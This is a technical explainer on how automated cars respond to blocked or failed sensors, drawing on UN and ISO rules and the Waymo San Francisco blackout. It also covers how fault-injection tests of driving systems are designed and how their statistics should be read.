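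Slowing down gives the car more time to use its remaining sensors, but it doesn't help with information that none of them can supply, such as the colour of a traffic light when the cameras are out.

Braking adds a risk of being hit from behind, and the risk grows with how hard the car brakes. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one second apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If a false alarm makes the first car brake at 7 m/s² and the second then brakes equally hard, they collide at a relative speed of about 38 km/h. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the second can brake at 7 m/s² and match its speed with almost 20 metres to spare. Because blockage alarms are often false, an alarm with no sign of an obstacle justifies gentle braking at most.

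Slow driving is also dangerous if it goes on for long. If a car continues at 50 km/h on a motorway, other vehicles approach it at a relative speed of nearly 60 km/h. At some point it is safer to leave the motorway.

### Giving up part of the automation

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, including roads, speeds and weather. A missing input can take a car outside that domain even if the road hasn't changed. For example, a system designed to change lanes only with working side radars must stop changing lanes when one of them is blocked, though it may still be able to keep its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead.

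UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies this idea to driver assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible and has to watch the road. If a failure affects only some features, the others may keep working if they still meet the regulation. The system should withdraw the affected feature gradually if that is safe, since suddenly losing steering support in a bend could surprise the driver.

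Partial withdrawal can leave the driver unsure what the car is still doing. A driver who hasn't noticed that the car no longer changes lanes may wait for it to do so, and one who believes that it still brakes for traffic may not brake at all. Regulation 171 therefore requires the car to show visually which features remain or which have gone. It also requires manufacturers to prevent rapid switching between active and standby near a design limit, which hysteresis can reduce. If the system detects that it is approaching such a limit, it must inform the driver in good time.

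### Handing over to the driver

A handover makes sense when the car can't complete its journey without the missing input but can keep itself safe until the driver takes over. Suppose a car at 30 m/s loses its LiDAR, takes 1 second to detect the fault and alert the driver, and the driver takes another 2.5 seconds to react. Before braking starts, the car travels

$$30\times(1+2.5)=105\ \text{m}.$$

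Braking at 7 m/s² adds $30^2/(2\times7)\approx64$ metres, for a total of 169. If the car had braked by itself as soon as it detected the fault, it would have stopped after 94 metres. Caesar and colleagues give the typical range of LiDAR as 50 to 150 metres, so with a handover the car could not stop in time even for an obstacle that was at the edge of that range when the LiDAR failed.

Regulation 157 allows much more time, because the driver may be busy with something else. If a failure leaves the system unable to meet the regulation, the system must demand a handover as soon as it detects the failure, and then keep driving. It may slow down but generally may not stop unless the situation requires it. Within 4 seconds of the demand, the warning must become more insistent and include a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver doesn't respond, the system may begin to stop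 the car 10 seconds after the demand at the earliest, and it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 300 metres in those 10 seconds and another 112 while braking at that rate.

The remaining sensors therefore have to be good enough for more than 400 metres of driving. As an exception, the regulation allows the system to begin stopping at once after a severe failure. The loss of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. If a system can't drive for 10 seconds without its LiDAR, the manufacturer can't use an ordinary handover when the LiDAR is lost.

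The driver may also be asleep or out of the seat, and the car may be unable to tell, for example because the cabin camera is blocked. Regulation 157 requires the system to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have confirmed within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the system can monitor fewer than two signs, it must warn the driver immediately, and it must demand a handover if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

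Even an available driver may do no better than the car. Low sun that blinds a forward camera also dazzles the driver, and fog reduces how far both can see. A handover helps most after a hardware failure, when the driver can still see what the failed sensor can't detect.

### Why a late warning can be worth little

In a supervised system, the car may continue at full speed until the driver intervenes. Suppose such a car is heading for a stationary lorry at 30 m/s and its blinded camera doesn't detect the lorry. If the driver reacts only to the alert, again after 2.5 seconds, and brakes at 7 m/s², the result depends on how early the alert comes:

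| Time to impact at the alert | Distance to the lorry | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 s | 60 m | none | Impact at 108 km/h |
| 3 s | 90 m | 15 m | Impact at 95 km/h |
| 4 s | 120 m | 45 m | Impact at 59 km/h |
| 5 s | 150 m | 75 m | Stops 11 m short |

The alert must come at least 4.6 seconds before the impact to prevent it, and has no effect if it comes less than 2.5 seconds before. A late alert adds little for a driver who is watching the road and may have noticed the lorry already, while a driver who isn't watching will probably need more than 2.5 seconds.

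An alert when the glare begins, before any obstacle is near, is much more useful because it gives the driver time to pay closer attention. A blockage detector should therefore be judged on timing as well as accuracy. In this example, a detector that flags every blinded camera still prevents no crash if the flag comes two seconds before the impact. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD includes late alerts of this kind.

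### Stopping

When the car can't continue safely and nobody takes over, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. This is justified if the car has lost all its forward sensors or the computer that processes their data, or if it has lost one sensor and the driver hasn't responded.

Under Regulation 157, the car should stop in the lowest-risk place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, and otherwise in its own lane. A system may only drive faster than 60 km/h if it can change lanes during this manoeuvre. The hazard lights come on, and after stopping the car must not move off again without manual input.

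A car needs side and rear sensors to reach the hard shoulder, so the failure that forces it to stop can also keep it from reaching the safest place to do so. If it can't detect the lane markings either, the regulation requires it to follow a suitable path based on the traffic and the road. Braking at 4 m/s² from 30 m/s, a car takes 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres to stop. If it has lost every sensor, it has to cover that distance using its last measurements, which become outdated as it brakes.

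A car that has stopped in a lane is an obstacle to other drivers. A driver approaching at 30 m/s, with the same reaction time and braking as before, needs 139 metres to stop. If fog limits the view to 100 metres, that driver still hits the car at about 85 km/h. The fog that makes the car stop also makes it dangerous to stop there, so the car should slow down and look for an exit well before its sensors become unusable.

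China's new mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, sets a similar order of preference for systems that rely on a driver as a fallback. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the car should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, or at least in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

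### Unlit traffic lights in San Francisco

A response that works for one car can fail if hundreds of cars need it at once. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis in the area all lost the same external signal, although their sensors still worked.

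Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's cars handled the San Francisco blackout. The cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions on the day of the blackout, but the requests came in faster than Waymo could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that some cars stopped where they were, others pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The service resumed on Sunday evening.

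To illustrate how such a backlog grows, suppose a company can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives 5 (the numbers are invented). In a power cut it receives 30, so the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car waits 15 minutes for an answer. If some of the waiting cars block junctions, traffic slows for everyone, including any staff on their way to move the cars.

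Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment, and says that they worked in smaller outages. It is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross more decisively. This helps because an unlit signal is ambiguous. The light may be off, or the car may have failed to detect a light that is on. As an illustration, suppose that each happens once in 10,000 junctions. A car that detects no light then has only a 50% chance that the signal is really off. If it knows that it is in an area where half the signals have no power, the probability rises to

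$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.0001}\approx99.99\%.$$

The missing signal looks the same in the camera image in both cases. The car also needs information about why signals are missing in that area, which is hard to get from one car's observations but can be obtained by sharing observations across a fleet.

The outage also shows the drawback of treating a stop as the safe default. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, called the scale of the disruption concerning, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't tell how many of the cars' stops were necessary. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about this and other incidents.

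### What the rules require when a sensor is blocked

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 will require automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on new light vehicles (those with a gross weight rating of up to 4,536 kg, according to NHTSA). The system must also monitor itself for malfunctions, including those caused only by an obstructed sensor, and show the driver a warning. The car may then continue without working emergency braking because the driver is in control.

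NHTSA adopted the standard in May 2024. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended the standard that November, clarifying the requirements for collision warnings and correcting an error in the test with an obstructed pedestrian. In that test, an obstruction hides the pedestrian from a working sensor, so the test assesses how the vehicle handles occlusion and provides little evidence of how it handles a dirty lens. A correction to the amendment took effect in January 2025. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from the test equipment supplier 4activeSystems, gives 1 September 2029 as the compliance date.

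The UN regulations on automated lane keeping and driver assistance go further, because the systems they cover control the car continuously. Regulation 171 requires a driver assistance system to detect failures that affect its safe operation, such as sensor blockage and misalignment. But the system only has to "aim to" detect when it is outside the conditions it was designed for. If it can't detect one of those conditions, the manufacturer has to document this and convince the approval authority that the system is still safe.

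Low sun could fall under either of these two requirements. The system has to detect glare on a clean lens if it counts as a blockage, but only has to try if it counts as a condition outside the design limits. A manufacturer could therefore gain approval for a system with a known gap in detection if the authority accepts that the driver will compensate, which requires the driver to notice a problem that the car can't report.

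Regulation 157 has stricter requirements, since the driver might not be watching the road. The system has to check itself continuously. For instance, after the car starts, the system must have detected at least one object as far away as its declared range. This check would reveal a LiDAR that still sends data but has lost half its range. The manufacturer also has to show how the system detects and compensates for conditions that reduce the range, for example by slowing down or handing control to the driver. A single perception error should not create a hazard, even if no component has failed.

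These are the provisions of Regulation 157 in force since January 2023 and of Regulation 171 as first issued in 2024. Changes to both were listed for a UN vote in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU.

At the same June session, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules include a draft UN regulation, provisionally numbered 185, which is not yet in force. In a notification dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will be adopted at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

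The co-chair of the drafting group says the draft regulation relies less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This approach can cover combinations of missing inputs that no fixed list of tests would include, but the result depends more on how well the assessor finds gaps in the manufacturer's argument.

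A proposed text summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says the requirements state when a car has to reach a minimal risk condition, but likewise leave open how it gets there and exactly how it ends up. In the guidance, the expected end state is a full stop with the parking brake on, and perhaps hazard lights. In April 2026, the engineering association SAE proposed clarifying that cars should aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules even when they don't rely on a driver as a fallback (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

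### Faults, limits and learned models

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization cover different parts of the same problem. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. If a cable works loose and the LiDAR stops sending data, engineers use this standard to assess how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in situations where the failure could cause harm, and whether a driver could prevent it. These assessments determine how rigorous the development has to be.

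ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as when a working camera faces low sun or a pedestrian is hidden behind a van. Engineers look for conditions in which the sensors or software are not good enough, including conditions not yet identified, and then either improve the system or restrict where it may operate. Regulation 157's provision on perception errors without a failure addresses the same kind of problem.

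ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for machine learning, including whether the training data cover the conditions in which the car will drive and how the developer shows that the model is safe enough. This guidance applies to a network that was never trained with LiDAR input missing, even if the car detects the failure correctly and passes on the flag.

One event can fall under all three documents. Suppose a heater on the LiDAR's window fails, ice forms, and a fusion network trained only on complete data misses a stationary car. The broken heater is a fault under ISO 26262, the LiDAR's inability to measure through ice is a limit under ISO 21448, and the gap in the training data falls under ISO/PAS 8800. If a different team works to each document, all three teams can complete their analyses without anyone checking what the network does when the ice alarm goes off.

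## Testing a driving system with inputs removed

A developer can test what a network does when the ice alarm goes off by icing up the sensor, or simulating the ice in software, and letting the car drive. Engineers call this fault injection because they cause the fault on purpose. The method also works for glare and occlusion, where nothing is broken.

### Injecting a fault step by step

1. Choose the patterns of missing inputs. Twelve sensors can fail singly in 12 ways and in pairs in $12\times11/2=66$ ways, so 78 patterns cover every loss of one or two sensors. All 4,096 patterns would be too many, so the developer adds only those larger losses that have a plausible common cause, such as a shared power supply, and partial losses such as a blocked sector.
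2. Choose when each loss starts and how long it lasts.
3. Remove the data at the point where the real fault would act.
4. Record whether the software flagged the loss and what the car then did.
5. Report the results for each pattern as well as the average.

The time at which a sensor fails determines what the test measures. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in a simulated scene. If the LiDAR fails ten seconds before that, the car has time to slow down, and the test measures how well it drives without LiDAR. If the LiDAR fails only half a second before, the test mostly measures how quickly the software detects the failure. The length of the failure also affects what is tested. A 0.2-second gap ends before a 0.3-second timer can detect it, while a permanent loss tests whether the car reaches a safe stop.

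Where an input is removed determines which parts of the system are tested. Zeroing the LiDAR features inside a fusion network tests only the network and whatever comes after it. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) intercept each camera image on a real car, alter it and pass it on in the same format with the same timestamp. This imitates dirt or glare well, but it can't test a timer that detects missing messages, because the messages still arrive on schedule.

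If the camera is blind and no flag goes up, the car may avoid an accident only because the road is empty. Without a record of the flag, that run looks the same as a good one. An average over all patterns can also hide one that is far more dangerous than the rest. Suppose each of the 78 patterns gets 300 runs and the car crashes in 1.3% of all runs. That could mean about four crashes under every pattern, or a crash in every run under one pattern and none under the others.

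### How many runs are enough

If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

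Running each of the 78 patterns 300 times takes 23,400 runs. Testing every combination of three start times and three durations raises the total to 210,600. The planner UniAD needed about 103 seconds per scene in *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on the open-source driving simulator CARLA. At that speed, 210,600 runs would take one machine about 251 days.

If all 23,400 runs finish without a failure, the average failure rate over the 78 patterns is below about 0.013%, but pooling the runs doesn't lower the 1% bound for any one pattern. The runs also have to be independent. Three hundred repeats of one scene with slightly different sensor noise give evidence about that scene but little about other roads.

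Lambertenghi and colleagues reduced the number of test runs by testing each fault at its highest severity first and trying lower severities only after a failure. This assumes that a stronger fault does more harm. But for one artificial effect, which draws the edges of objects over the image, the network's steering error on recorded data was larger at low severities. Because the car completed its run at the highest severity, they never tested it at the lower severities that had caused the largest errors.

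### Recorded drives and closed loops

In an open-loop test, the system processes a recorded drive, and the developer compares its planned path with the one the human driver took. The system's plan does not affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, on the road or in a simulator, the system controls the car, and its actions change what the sensors measure next.

Suppose a smeared lens makes a network steer one degree too far left in every frame. An open-loop test records a small, constant error. In a closed-loop test, the car keeps turning and soon leaves its lane unless the network corrects the drift. A network that steers too far left in one frame and too far right in the next may have a larger open-loop error and still drive fairly straight.

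Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners differently even when the sensors are healthy. In DriveE2E's open-loop test, the planner VAD had an average error of 0.89 metres from the recorded path, compared with 1.08 metres for UniAD. In the closed-loop test, UniAD completed 47% of the scenes successfully and VAD completed 35%.

### What a planner does with blank images

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Past and Future*, tested their camera-only planner BridgeAD on nuScenes recordings with some or all of the images removed. The trajectory error is the average distance from the human driver's path over the next three seconds, and the collision rate is how often the planned path runs into a recorded road user:

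| Images | Trajectory error | Collision rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All six cameras | 0.59 m | 0.09% |
| Front camera only | 0.68 m | 0.22% |
| Blank | 2.76 m | 1.83% |

Blank camera images multiplied BridgeAD's collision rate by about twenty. More surprisingly, over 98% of the plans it made from them still counted as free of collisions. ST-P3, an older planner in the same paper, had an error of 2.11 metres with its cameras working, not much better than BridgeAD's error with blank images.

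Even without a view of the road, BridgeAD still receives a command to turn left, turn right or go straight, and it stores its predictions and plans from the last three frames. At the two annotated frames a second in nuScenes, this memory covers 1.5 seconds, so after a longer blackout it holds only predictions and plans made during the blackout. The planner has also learned from training how cars usually move after each command, and its plan during a blackout is probably close to that average. In quiet recorded traffic, an average path rarely hits anything within three seconds.

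Many planners also receive the car's own speed and recent motion, which BridgeAD deliberately omits. AD-MLP, a planner that uses only this information, had scored well in open-loop tests on nuScenes. Yu and colleagues ran it on their more varied junction scenes, where its average error was 8.36 metres and it completed 1% of the scenes. A planner that receives the car's speed could therefore pass an open-loop test on easy roads with blank images, because it barely needs the images there.

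BridgeAD's 0.09% collision rate with working cameras is an equally poor guide to how it performs in dangerous situations. In NeuroNCAP's dangerous simulated scenarios, the same version of the planner collided in 76.2% of runs without a separate step to correct its planned path. The blank-image test was open-loop only, so nobody knows how much further BridgeAD would have driven with blank images.

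### Damaged sensors on simulated routes

In August 2026, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, published a closed-loop test in CARLA of their fusion network, VG-SAF. The software that damages the training data also produces a mask $M$ with a value between 0 (untouched) and 1 (destroyed) for each pixel or grid cell. VG-SAF learns to predict a variance $V$ for each of them, with the target

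$$\log V=\log V_{\text{clean}}+\alpha M.$$

With $\alpha=3$, the variance of a destroyed pixel should be about 20 times its clean value. The network then gives high-variance features less weight and shifts weight from the less reliable sensor to the other. On the road, the network has to estimate the variance without the mask.

The test used 36 routes with an average length of 1.5 kilometres. For each route, the software picked one of eight camera faults and one of five LiDAR faults, then applied the camera fault, the LiDAR fault or both to every frame. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction, such as a collision or a red light:

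| Network | Camera damaged | LiDAR damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Camera only | 18.4 | – | – |
| LiDAR only | – | 16.8 | – |
| Fusion with equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser (fusion by attention) | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF leads in every column, but the evidence for its advantage is weaker than the size of the leads makes it look. The scores are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of about 5 to 7 points for VG-SAF and TransFuser. The leads of 10.5 and 8.5 points with one damaged sensor are a little under two standard errors, and the lead of 13.7 points with both damaged is about two and a half. VG-SAF had also trained on the same types of fault, although the test used new routes and newly drawn severities. If TransFuser's training included no damaged data, part of VG-SAF's lead comes from its training rather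 than its gates.

The comparison includes no results with healthy sensors, so it doesn't show how much the faults lower the scores. It also tests each single-sensor network only with its own sensor damaged. Comparing VG-SAF with a LiDAR-only network when the camera is damaged would be more useful, because it would show whether VG-SAF gains anything from the damaged camera or would do better to ignore it.

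Every fault lasted for the whole route, so the test covers driving with a known kind of damage but not the moment the damage starts. The most severe LiDAR fault filled the scan with false returns, and none removed the scan entirely. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their gates stop working properly when a signal is lost completely, and they suggest adding a separate sensor-health signal. Their measurements support this. Total loss of the LiDAR lowered the network's trust score for it by 0.47, but total loss of the camera lowered the camera's score by only 0.11.

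### Faults on a real street

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested 72 ways of disturbing camera and LiDAR data, first on recordings and then, where the software was fast enough, on a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h along a public street. One driving system used a small network to steer from camera images, and the other grouped nearby LiDAR points to find obstacles and planned a path around them.

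The results on recordings were a poor guide to how the car drove on the street. One method of thinning out the LiDAR points removed 26% of the usual detections on average, yet the car completed its run at the highest severity. Another method removed only 3%, but the car crashed at the two higher severities. A camera filter that keeps only fine detail barely changed the steering on recordings, but with the filter at full strength, the car hit an obstacle after 96% of the route.

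The rank correlation between steering error on recordings and failure on the street was 0.56 across all settings and 0.40 for lost LiDAR detections. None of the five camera settings with the largest steering errors was among the five worst on the street. This comparison is weak because each setting seems to have had only one run. If so, many settings tie for worst at a 100% failure rate, and by the formula above, a single run without a failure rules out only failure rates over 95%.

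One reason for the mismatch is that an average doesn't show when detections were missed. In the LiDAR runs without a failure, the system detected at least 94% of vehicles within five metres, but it sometimes lost parked cars for a few frames, and each time the planner had to change its path. A vehicle missed in one frame of every twenty has the same average detection rate as one missed for a full second in every twenty seconds, but the second case is more likely to end in a crash.

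Speed was the main obstacle to moving simulated faults from recordings to the car. Two detailed snow simulations took an average of 22 and 36 seconds per LiDAR scan, but the limit on the car was 0.2 seconds. The simpler simulation that replaced them keeps each point at distance $d$ with probability $e^{-\alpha d}$ and adds some false returns near the car. With $\alpha=0.02$ per metre, for example, it keeps 82% of the points at 10 metres and 14% at 100 metres.

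The researchers also ran road tests with real mud and raindrops on the windscreen, in low sun and on a wet road. The original camera network completed one of these 12 runs. After further training on artificially disturbed images, it completed all 12. However, 12 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%, and the three runs with mud are consistent with a rate of up to 63%. The network had also trained on the street where it was tested, so a different street could have produced more failures.

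### Injecting errors after perception

A developer can also bypass the sensors and change the list of objects that the planner receives. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this in 18,356 simulated runs, injecting errors in 9,661 of them. The car had to find a gap between five vehicles crossing a junction. Collisions happened in only about 1% of normal runs. Compared with those runs, hiding one vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and hiding everything within an angle of 40 to 60 degrees multiplied them by 4.9. Adding a nonexistent vehicle multiplied the odds by 2.2, and delaying the data by 0.3 or 0.6 seconds multiplied them by 1.8.

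These factors probably understate the harm of a lasting fault. In half of the settings, the software decided once, at the start of each run, whether to apply the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, this produces an error in only 18% of those runs, but the other 82% are still counted as runs with errors switched on. If the settings had equal numbers of runs, about four in ten of the "faulty" runs had no fault. Recording whether each fault was active would have allowed a cleaner comparison.

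In the other half of the settings, the software decided every 14.5 milliseconds whether to hide a vehicle. Even when the probability of hiding it was 50%, a hidden vehicle reappeared after 29 milliseconds on average. Neither kind of setting resembles spray that hides a vehicle for two seconds during the approach.

Nascimento and colleagues also measured the smallest distance to another vehicle, which fell on average from 8.6 to 7.0 metres when errors were switched on. This measure is useful because nearly every run ends without a collision. For instance, misjudging how far the vehicles were from the junction clearly reduced the distance, but its effect on collisions was too uncertain to establish. The method is fast and works for any combination of sensors, but it can't show whether a real fault would have been flagged or whether a fusion network would have compensated with another sensor.

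### How test data can hide the problem

A test scene reconstructed from a car's own recordings leaves out anyone who stayed hidden from the car, such as a cyclist behind a lorry. DriveE2E avoids this by using cameras mounted high above 15 junctions in Beijing, which recorded nearly everyone. Yu and colleagues then removed the road users that the test car's cameras could not have seen, to imitate a scene recorded from the car. The driving scores changed as follows:

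| Planner | Everyone present | Unseen vehicles removed | All unseen road users removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AD-MLP | 29.01 | 29.87 | 29.57 |
| TCP | 48.47 | 47.53 | 46.66 |
| VAD | 62.29 | 64.17 | 65.89 |
| UniAD | 77.62 | 76.80 | 78.49 |

For VAD, the scenes became easier as more hidden road users disappeared. Yu and colleagues draw this conclusion in general, but the results for the other systems are less clear. UniAD first got worse and then better, and TCP got worse both times, which is hard to explain by the drop in road users. AD-MLP doesn't observe other road users, so its small gain can come only from having fewer of them to hit, or from chance. Without repeated runs, differences of one or two points are hard to interpret. The stronger argument for roadside recordings is that a test without hidden road users can't measure how a car deals with them, regardless of how the average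 score changes.

In DriveE2E, the other road users follow their recorded paths and don't react to the test car. If the car slows down because its LiDAR has failed, a recorded vehicle behind may hit it, although a real driver would have braked. This kind of test can therefore penalise slowing down, which is one of the most sensible responses to a missing input.

Developers can also remove difficult cases when they clean the data. Xiong and colleagues, for example, excluded frames without tracked vehicles. Nascimento and colleagues discarded runs in which the simulator crashed, and kept roughly the same share of runs with and without errors. Discarding these runs does little harm if the crashes are unrelated to the faults. But if a missing input crashes the driving software itself, the crash is a test result and should be counted.

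### How well simulated faults represent real ones

A black or zero-filled image is a fair stand-in for a camera that has lost power, provided that the real software also produces zeros in that case. It is a poor one for most other faults:

| Real fault | Common stand-in | What the stand-in leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Black image | Bright, spreading glare that spares part of the view and comes and goes as the car turns |
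| Mud on the lens | Black rectangle | Soft edges, partly transparent areas, and the same position for minutes |
| Dark car in the rain | Points deleted at random | The loss of nearly all returns from one vehicle while the road around it looks normal |
| Pedestrian behind a van | Random gaps in her track | An absence of several seconds, often with no earlier track |

Black images are also unusually easy to detect, so a blockage detector that catches all of them may still miss glare. Deleting LiDAR points independently can likewise make the test too easy. If 86% of the points are deleted this way, a nearby car with 200 points still has about 28 scattered over its outline, which may be enough to detect it.

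The street tests allow a rough comparison between simulated and real faults. With simulated glare, the camera network failed at the three highest of five severity levels, and in real low sun it crashed in all three runs. With simulated raindrops, it completed its run even at the highest severity, but with real raindrops it failed in all three runs. The real runs used a longer route, which explains some of the difference. Still, a developer who tested only with simulated raindrops would have concluded that rain on the windscreen was harmless.

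A simulated fault can look realistic but occur at the wrong moments. In the braking example, obstacles are present in 7.5% of real LiDAR failures but only 2% of random deletions. Suppose the car misses half of the obstacles whenever it has no LiDAR. Random deletion would then produce 10 missed obstacles per 1,000 frames without LiDAR, compared with about 38 on the road. A developer who knows how often obstacles accompany real failures can correct the total by reporting results separately for frames with and without an obstacle.

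Crude artificial faults can still be useful in training, since the retrained camera network coped with real mud after training on artificial patterns. In testing, the simulated fault has to resemble the real one more closely, because the result is supposed to predict what will happen on the road. A practical check is to put real mud on the lens for a few drives, imitate the same mud in software on the same route, and compare both the flags and the driving. If the results differ, running more simulations with the same imitation won't correct the error.
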